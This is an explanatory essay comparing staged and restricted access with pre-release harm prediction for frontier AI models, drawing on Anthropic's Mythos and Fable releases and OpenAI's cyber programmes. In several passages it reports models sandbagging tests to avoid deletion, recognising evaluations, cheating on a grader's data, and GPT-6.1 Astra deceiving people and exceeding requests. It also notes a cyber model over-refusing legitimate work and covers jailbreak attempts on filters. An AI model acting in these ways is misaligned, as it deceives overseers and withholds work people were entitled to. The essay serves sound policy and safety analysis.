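# Staged and restricted access versus predicting harm before release of frontier AI models

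## What releasing a frontier model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Training produces its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or a block of code, into an output. When training ends, only the company that built the model can run it. The company must then decide who else may use it, for which purposes, and how soon.

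A company can keep a frontier model for its own staff, give access to a handful of outside organizations, offer it to anyone who signs up or pays (a general release), or publish the weights for anyone to copy. It can also sell one version and withhold another. The company has to make this choice with poor information. Its testers can measure how well the model finds software flaws, but they can't observe how millions of people use it until those people have access, and by then some of the harm may have happened.

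"Release" and "deployment" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "release" as making a trained model available to others and "deployment" as putting a system into operational use, so a company can deploy a model among its own staff for months without releasing it. Legal definitions vary. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count.

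### How people reach a model

A frontier model's first users are usually the developer's own employees. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Employees already use the model for real work at this stage, often under looser rules than any customer will get. They may use a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with any request, give the model access to private code, or let it start training runs for other models. Outsiders see very little of this because internal use produces no customer complaints or press reviews, and independent researchers cannot test the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies govern internal use, is based on the expectation that the most advanced future systems will all go through this phase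 first.

Some laws cover developers' internal use of their models. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their own use of a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer's legal duties in the European Union can also begin with internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

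Most people use a model through a hosted service, such as a chatbot on a website or phone. The model runs on computers the company owns or rents, and the user sees only what the interface shows. A programming interface, or API, lets other people's software use the same model. A bank's program, for example, can have it summarize ten thousand documents overnight. Some companies also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can change the model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

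A developer that offers a model through a hosted service or an API keeps control of the weights. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this arrangement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as providing the model's abilities through a controlled interface, where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds that an API lets the provider track risky activity and limit how fast anyone can send requests. This control also limits outside researchers, who can study only what the interface exposes.

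A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how it is used. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Many of these models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers keep the training data and code private. Open weights have considerable benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and a small team can adapt it to a language that no large firm serves. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a malicious user can remove the safeguards by retraining the model or deleting the code that enforces them, and the developer cannot see it happen. The largest models need powerful computers, which limits who can run them, though anyone with enough money can rent one.

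### What a developer can take back

A company that hosts its model can repair it for every user at once, close a single account, or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. It later suspended access to both, then restored it. A company can reverse an internal deployment in the same way if somebody there notices the problem and has the authority to act.

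Withdrawing access to a model stops only future use. If a customer has already used the model to write a working attack on software, the attack still exists after the company closes the account. Customers can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, which is called distillation. Some of the original model's ability then survives in a system its developer does not control.

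Open weights do not allow even this partial retreat. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will stop a casual searcher, but a determined one will find a saved copy. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a European code that AI companies can sign, lists withdrawal and recall among the steps for a developer whose model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk. A developer can take both steps with a hosted model but has no way to recall published weights.

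Between closed and open release, a developer can send the weights to approved researchers and ask them not to share the files. Solaiman calls this unreliable as a technical control, because recipients can pass on the files or their login details, though it still makes wider access harder. Weights can also be stolen. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets everything that open publication would have given, including the freedom to remove the safeguards, and the developer may not know that a copy exists.

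The order of these steps matters because a developer can host a model for a year and then publish the weights, but it cannot go back to hosted-only access once the weights are public.

### Three sources of harm

People arguing about release quickly misunderstand each other when one is thinking of terrorists and another of software bugs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), sorts the dangers by which actor, if any, intends the harm. Three of its categories are directly relevant to who should have access.

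Deliberate misuse occurs when a user instructs the model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.

Accidents happen in ordinary use, when nobody wants the bad result. For example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) runs a power grid without the information that one transmission line needs maintenance, it might overload the line and cause a blackout.

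The remaining category, which Shah and colleagues call misalignment, covers harmful actions that the model takes unprompted and "knows" its developer did not intend. For example, a system might give a confident answer that passes human checking even though it has the information to tell that the answer is wrong. They use "know" very broadly, to cover biases left by training as well as anything like a plan, so the category does not require conscious motives.

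They also describe structural risks, which arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. A decision about one model's release has little effect on these risks.

The categories overlap. A misaligned model might find a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The distinction is still useful because limits on access affect each source of harm differently. Checking users' identities and purposes is a natural defense against misuse, since a hospital's security team is less likely than an anonymous buyer to attack a hospital. These checks do much less to prevent accidents, which honest and competent users have too. Starting with a small group does help with accidents, because fewer people rely on the model while its faults are being found. Shah and colleagues list vetted access among the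 remedies for misuse and staged deployment among the remedies for mistakes. Neither remedy fits unprompted actions well, because these depend on how the developer trained the model and on what the model can reach, and they can do harm inside the company before any outsider has an account.

California lawmakers' definition of catastrophic risk covers more than one of these sources. It includes a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The definition applies where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

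### Tests, filters and limits on access

Before release, the main source of evidence is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do in a given field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among AI developers, describes three ways to judge a model from such tests, illustrated here with biological weapons. The easiest is comparison. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology questions than an older one the developer already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is no more dangerous. A more demanding approach is to look for bottlenecks. If experts believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can supply them. The most direct and most laborious approach is simulation, where novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch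 of the real process, with and without the model, and the developer compares their success rates.

Each of these measures ability. Harm also depends on other things, such as how many people want to misuse the ability, what else stands in their way and whether the developer's safeguards hold. Developers connect ability to harm with threat models, which are detailed accounts of who might do damage and by what steps. They then set a threshold in advance. If the model scores below it, they argue that the model cannot give serious help and does not need special safeguards. If it scores above, they have to show that their safeguards are good enough, usually by asking a "red team" to try to defeat them.

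Pre-release prediction means judging from tests and argument how much harm a model's general release would cause. Companies that sign the European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, to leave a safety margin for the chance that their tests missed something, and to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

A common safeguard is the misuse classifier, a separate filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It supplements the main model's refusal training and can catch requests the model would have answered. Anthropic used classifiers in Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When one was triggered, an older, less capable model answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch,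 but admitted that the filters caught some harmless requests. Some of these errors are hard to engineer away, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair and an attacker looking for one to exploit may type the same sentence, and a filter that processes only that sentence has to treat them alike.

With restricted access, the developer deals with that difficulty by considering who the user is. It limits a model, or some of its abilities, to approved users or purposes, with or without a plan to widen access later. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to widen it further, hold it or withdraw it. These are separate choices, but they are often combined, and the European code puts both under a single entry on "staging", along with keeping the weights private at first.

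Staged release and restricted access are separate choices. Suppose a company offers a new coding model to a random 1% of its subscribers, then to 10%, then to everyone, and reads the error reports before each step to decide whether to continue. That release is staged, even though the company vets nobody. If the company also licenses a version without the security filter to forty approved firms and never intends to add another, it is restricting access to that version without staging its release.

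Actual programs can be harder to classify. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organizations, as it had done with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. The company said it planned to expand access steadily, while Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a broader program for vetted users had no clear timeline. Such a program is restricted from the start, but it is also staged only if the company goes on to expand access.

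There are three competing views on how a developer should decide about release. Advocates of prediction think the developer should use tests and argument to estimate how much harm a general release would do, and go ahead only if that harm is acceptable. Advocates of staged and restricted access think some of the most important facts appear only in use, so the developer should start with a few users it has reason to trust and admit more as it learns. Opponents of gatekeeping think no company should choose who gets a powerful technology, because making that choice itself helps to concentrate power, as Solaiman warns of gated access.

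## The case for predicting harm before release

The case for prediction starts with harms that nobody can undo. A company can switch off a faulty feature and refund its customers, but it can't recall a virus that somebody built with a model's help. If a general release could contribute to such a harm, the first sign of a mistake would be people dying, so the developer has to judge the risk beforehand with whatever tests and arguments it has.

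Most of the people at risk also never agreed to it. Someone who opens an account accepts some risk in exchange for using the model, but the people an engineered virus would infect may never have heard of the product. This also counts against relying on a small first group of users. With most products, fewer users means fewer people in danger, but a single user with a weapon can endanger millions. A developer that admits only a thousand people has therefore limited the number of possible attackers but not the number of possible victims.

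Another argument is that whoever releases a product should first show that it is safe. The developer knows the most about its model and earns the money from it, while everybody bears the risk. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, gives this imbalance as a reason to regulate, along with competition that tempts companies to skimp on safety. As a warning, Salvador cites an American company whose liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The company had tested it for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity.

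The developer should have to show before release, with a margin for error, that the risk is below a level it stated in advance. It doesn't have to prove the product harmless, which nobody can do for a general-purpose product. If the tests are inconclusive, a company that accepts this burden of proof would wait, while an ordinary software company would ship. Waiting deprives patients, programmers and security teams of a tool that would have helped them. That loss is easiest to justify for the few abilities whose worst outcome is catastrophic, and the case for waiting is much weaker for everything else.

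### Approval by a regulator

At present, developers usually decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release. Under approval regulation, a company can't legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. The US already regulates aircraft and drugs this way. Salvador lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who have publicly supported the idea for frontier AI.

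The proposal mainly follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying a new type of aircraft. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computation, a company would apply for permission, giving a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would also check the company's security, because thieves could take the weights during training. While training ran, the regulator would list requirements for that particular model, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Approval would come with conditions on how the company could deploy the model and what safety measures it had to maintain.

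Salvador warns that a company might avoid the process by using its model only internally, that the computation threshold might cover harmless models, and that the paperwork might slow American companies down. The hardest problems are scientific. Someone has to write requirements that are sufficient for safety and invent experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Aircraft inspectors can draw on known physics and decades of crash investigations, but AI has nothing comparable. A new approval agency would face the same gaps in evidence that companies face now, although it would have less reason to interpret them generously.

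Neither the United States nor the European Union requires this kind of approval. When Salvador wrote, the main federal measure was a reporting requirement in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model, but no official has to approve it. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks, but developers still decide when to release. The European code of practice sets out how they can meet these requirements.

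### One threat from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a complete prediction about biological weapons. Anthropic had decided to offer the model only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill with software flaws, but it also assessed the biological risk of a general release.

Predicting harm begins with a threat model, and Anthropic used two. In one, people with roughly an undergraduate science degree use the model to make and deploy a known biological or chemical weapon. In the other, a moderately funded team with expert support creates a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Testers look for different things in each case, because beginners mostly need existing knowledge organized, while an expert team needs ideas it would not have had. Anthropic measured the model's help against the tools available in 2023, which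 keeps gradual gains over many models from becoming part of the baseline.

For the capability evaluations, Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of the model saved during training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. The tests covered planning how to acquire and produce a virus, answering virology questions about images, and designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. In another test, the model had to design new genetic sequences from a small amount of data. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same problem to 57 specialists since 2018, so Anthropic could compare the model with them.

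Anthropic then ran a human uplift trial, comparing people who had the model with people who did not. It gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours each to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

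These groups were small. An earlier group averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although it used an even older model, Claude Opus 4.5. It had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours, which may explain the difference, but so may chance. The trial also measured only what people could write down. Someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from producing a working virus, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

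Red-teaming covers what a fixed test might miss. More than a dozen specialists questioned the model about every stage of an attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. They valued how quickly it summarized unfamiliar fields. But it favored complicated plans over workable ones, and one expert said that some of its advice "would actually guarantee failure."

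| Evidence | Result for Mythos Preview | Level that Anthropic treats as notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA designs that evade screening | Designs either assembled or evaded screening, but did not reliably do both | Working designs for all ten pathogens that evade at least one screening method |
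| Designing genetic sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human specialists, below the best | 75th percentile, then the best specialist |
| Virus protocol trial | 4.3 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 |
| Expert ratings | Median of 2, no 4s | Median of 2 for known weapons; at least a third of experts giving a 4 for new ones |

The model met the threshold on tests of written knowledge but not on tests that required a whole procedure to work. In a separate trial with a similar result, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours using the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

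The developer then has to work out what its safeguards would stop. Anthropic used misuse classifiers, with exemptions for approved users. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters. Because few people had access to Mythos Preview, the bounty program had to rely on attacks against Anthropic's generally available models.

The last step is an overall judgment, which at Anthropic is made by an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. For known weapons, the company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards anyway and called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible." For new weapons, it concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the model fell short of the relevant threshold and that the risk would stay low even after a general release. No formula connects 4.3 critical failures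 to either conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that how much danger the measured help creates depends on factors that are hard to quantify, such as hands-on laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting materials.

### Saturated tests and personal judgment

Once every new model passes a capability test, the test is "saturated," and another pass reveals little about how much further a model's abilities go. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from the public Cybench collection, in all ten attempts at each. It also did so well on a set of automated AI-research tasks that Anthropic stopped using them to decide whether the model had crossed the company's threshold.

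Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment in concluding that Mythos Preview could not dramatically speed up AI research. The officer had talked to staff, watched them work and decided that the model was not close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. It was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than it had been for any earlier model.

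Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, called this kind of decision a matter of "vibes." He agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the trial submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If nobody sets a limit in advance, such results can rise with every model without anyone ever stopping a release.

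A developer can also change its risk rating without a new test score. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it had raised this rating to low, citing uncertainty following disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was right to revise its estimate, but it did so in response to incidents.

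One reply is to build harder tests that resemble real work, as Anthropic did in cybersecurity when it asked models to exploit actual flaws in an older version of Firefox. Another is to treat a model as dangerous when tests can't settle whether it is. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview had crossed the known-weapons threshold, it protected the model as though it had. This approach depends less on measuring the exact level of ability, but it requires safeguards that work.

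### Missed abilities and hurried testers

Testers can also miss an ability that the model has. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the standard supporting software and 427 times faster with an experimental version, so a developer that tried only the standard setup would have underestimated the model. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited how much text some models could work with during its tests. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and saw no reason to change its earlier conclusions.

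Developers try to draw out a model's full capabilities by removing safeguards, supplying tools and rewriting prompts after each failure. These methods help when the testing is clumsy, but less when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

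Cheating inflates scores. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check every top score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also monitors for cheating but treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

Outside testers might catch what a developer overlooks or would prefer not to find, but they need time. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the Opus 4.6 system card, which says that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, received an early version on January 24 and another on January 26. The card describes Apollo's testing as preliminary. An outside group that tested Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research was also short of time. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished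 project, and the lack of time contributed to its missing the fifth. Such a result gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, while a safety prediction needs an upper bound.

Anthropic's staff had the same difficulty. Before employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, a team spent 24 hours checking it for dangerous behavior. The most worrying behavior turned up only later, during monitored use inside the company.

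Outside reviewers often depend on the developer's terms as well. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's own report as evidence. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. A developer can also decline a test altogether. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a case in which AISI did not get a new model before release.

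Giving testers more time and access would fix part of this problem. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It argues that without such access, governments and other outsiders may soon struggle to verify a company's claims that it can control its model. Developers could choose to open their systems earlier, or a law could require them to, without any scientific breakthrough.

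### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, that behavior is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. As Apollo Research points out, a model that can both deceive people and recognize tests could look harmless until its developer deployed it.

Researchers have measured models' awareness of being tested in several ways, and their figures do not form a single trend. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Reading the model's answers would have missed nearly all of this awareness. Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview and found signs that it was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests.

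The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are higher. In a pre-release test by AISI, the model considered in 96 percent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Anthropic's audit used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. That figure was 43 percent, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

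The 96 percent figure measures only suspicion, which may be harmless by itself. A model that suspects a test on almost every task, real or artificial, might behave the same way on all of them. A developer needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of this change for Mythos 5.2.

Some testers have already had to discount their own results. Apollo found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned the testing so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much from them. AISI found that Mythos Preview did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the model would behave differently outside a test.

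When a model detects that it may be in a test, its good behavior becomes ambiguous, but bad behavior is still strong evidence of a problem. This affects predictions about biological weapons less than predictions about misalignment, because the model may still write the best protocol it can. The test would understate its ability only if it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, and AISI has built software that simulates the conditions of real use. They can also replay real work, as Anthropic did when it ran an early version of Mythos Preview on a week of its employees' coding requests. Anthropic has also suppressed the activity inside a model that accompanies awareness of a test, to see whether the model's behavior got worse.

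These methods reduce the uncertainty, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limits of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

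### A release that testing stopped

Testing can still change what a company does. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. People expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

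OpenAI shelved a new model that had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for further directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons in a statement in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The test results led OpenAI to give up a launch that was weeks away, even though its rivals constantly release new models. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra could tell it was being tested, it misbehaved visibly enough for testers to notice. Prediction works best in cases like this, where testers have observed bad behavior. A model that behaved well in the same tests would have been much harder to judge.

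OpenAI also set its own standard for release and judged for itself that the model did not meet it. Nobody can now check whether that decision prevented any harm, because a cancelled release produces no record of what people would have done with the model. If the tests exaggerated the danger, customers lost a useful model and neither they nor OpenAI will find out.

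## The case for staged and restricted access

Advocates of staged and restricted access want a developer to learn from real use while limiting the harm a mistake can do. Cancelling a model like GPT-6.1 Astra rules out that learning. Their argument has several premises, and a particular program may rely on only one or two.

The case for staged and restricted access starts from the claim that a model's harm depends on people and surroundings that testers can't reproduce. A system's owner can run an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, as a routine check, but a stranger who runs the same exploit commits a crime. The damage a stranger can do depends on whether the owner has installed the latest security updates, which no test of the model can measure. Users also change what a model can do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that people were drawing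 increasingly strong hacking abilities out of existing models by building better supporting software and giving the models more computing time. A test score from launch day can therefore understate what a model can do six months later, even though its weights are the same.

Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage its faults can do. Suppose a fault does damage once in every 10,000 sessions. If a thousand people each used the model once a day, this would happen about once every ten days, and the developer could repair the fault after the first report or two. With a hundred million daily users, it would happen 10,000 times on the first day. Limiting the number of users gives little protection against misuse, so developers who worry about misuse also choose their first users carefully.

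Early users also produce evidence. OpenAI has said, "We learn the most by putting these systems into the world carefully." Security researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber complained that it kept refusing legitimate work. On an internal test of advanced hacking requests, it completed 57.3 percent, while its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 percent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The feedback led the company to loosen a restriction. Users whom the developer picked for their honesty are less likely to produce evidence for tightening one.

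Finally, a delay can give defenders time to prepare. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, maintainers who get the model before attackers do can fix those flaws first. The delay helps only if attackers would otherwise get a similar ability soon and if defenders can act on what they learn. This makes the argument much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, because a software company can issue a fix within days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best.

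### From GPT-2 to selected users

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for the way it published GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, watching for misuse between releases.

OpenAI staged this release by model size. It could stop at any stage, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published. It also had no control over what others built. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, so withholding OpenAI's version for the remaining months did little to protect people.

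Hosting models let developers stage a release in a different way, by admitting more people instead of publishing a larger model. Toby Shevlane argued for this kind of control in his 2022 work on structured access. A year later, Solaiman arranged the options on a gradient from fully closed, through staged release, hosted use, API access and downloadable weights, to fully open. Staged release fits a little awkwardly on that scale, since a developer can also move in stages between any two of the other options.

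Not every model needs staging. If a new model is only slightly more capable than those already on sale, the developer has little to learn by holding it back. Staging also adds little when a developer's tests reliably bring out dangerous abilities, its threshold for release leaves room for error, its filters resist attack and it monitors users well. Staging matters most when a developer that is bad at predicting harm or blocking misuse builds a much more capable model.

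For years, big jumps were rare, which was a reason not to worry much about staging. But by Anthropic's own account, Claude Mythos Preview needed it. The company described the model as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to put such a model on general sale.

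The developers that most need a staged release may be the worst at running one, because a company that tests its models carelessly probably reads its early users' reports carelessly too.

### What a developer can restrict

The most obvious restriction is on who may use a model. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security workers, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply a legal name, address and registration number. A firm that does penetration testing (breaking into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses) can qualify for broader access by also showing a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw.

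A developer can also restrict what people use a model for. OpenAI lets its approved security users work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It can't tell from a conversation whether a user has that permission, so a rule like this depends on contracts and records of what people did. This is why Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, and why OpenAI warned that customers who want it to keep no records might get less access to its most permissive models.

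Misuse classifiers restrict particular abilities, such as writing exploits, and leave the rest of the model alone.

Limits on the amount of use are cruder but easier to enforce. A cap on requests slows distillation, for example. Anthropic also limits how many people at each organization can use its less restricted models, to 75 for one level of access and 25 for the highest. In its API console, an organization that goes over the limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under.

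A cautious developer might also withhold fine-tuning and supporting software for the first few weeks, because fine-tuning can strip out safeguards and good supporting software can raise a model's abilities. Withholding the software only slows people down, however, because API customers can write their own.

A newer approach restricts the model's output. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't tell Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which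 security firms such as CrowdStrike and NCC Group use the model on behalf of customers who never get access to it. This approach lets far more organizations benefit than a developer could vet one by one. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so somebody still has to check that the code belongs to the customer.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated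 testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead offer it through a program described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, and do penetration testing.

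Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic also promised to publish a report within 90 days on the lessons and any fixes it could disclose.

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Its assessment under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. The formal process of prediction therefore gave Anthropic no reason to hold back a model it considered too dangerous to sell. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks could be very harmful without being a catastrophe in the policy's sense. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could also have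 ended it at any time.

Project Glasswing was mainly a head start for defenders. In August, Anthropic described it as time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious people. The company expected that time to be short, having predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

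The choice of users fits this purpose. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it brought in power, water and healthcare companies and required each to meet its security standards. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria make sense for deciding whose software to repair first, but a company studying how the public would misuse a model would choose a very different group.

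Anthropic could learn a good deal about software from Glasswing, but little about misuse. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company learned that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. It arranged to test its new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. That was a reasonable way to test filters, since Opus had ordinary customers, some of whom would try to get around them. But it meant that the evidence about safeguards would come from a different model than the restricted one.

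Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to give all its users access to models of this class once it had safeguards that detected and blocked the most dangerous outputs. It did not announce how good those safeguards would have to be.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

General release came sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. On June 2, the company had not yet developed strong enough safeguards, but on June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company may have finished its testing that week, but outsiders had no stated standard for checking the change.

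Anthropic published some evidence for its new view. Outsiders in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around them on almost any request. However, the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In Anthropic's own trials, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but those trials did not include attempts to evade the filters.

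On the same day, organizations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. The company could thus match the restrictions to each user's work, without giving vaccine researchers hacking capabilities or bank security teams advanced virology that they don't need.

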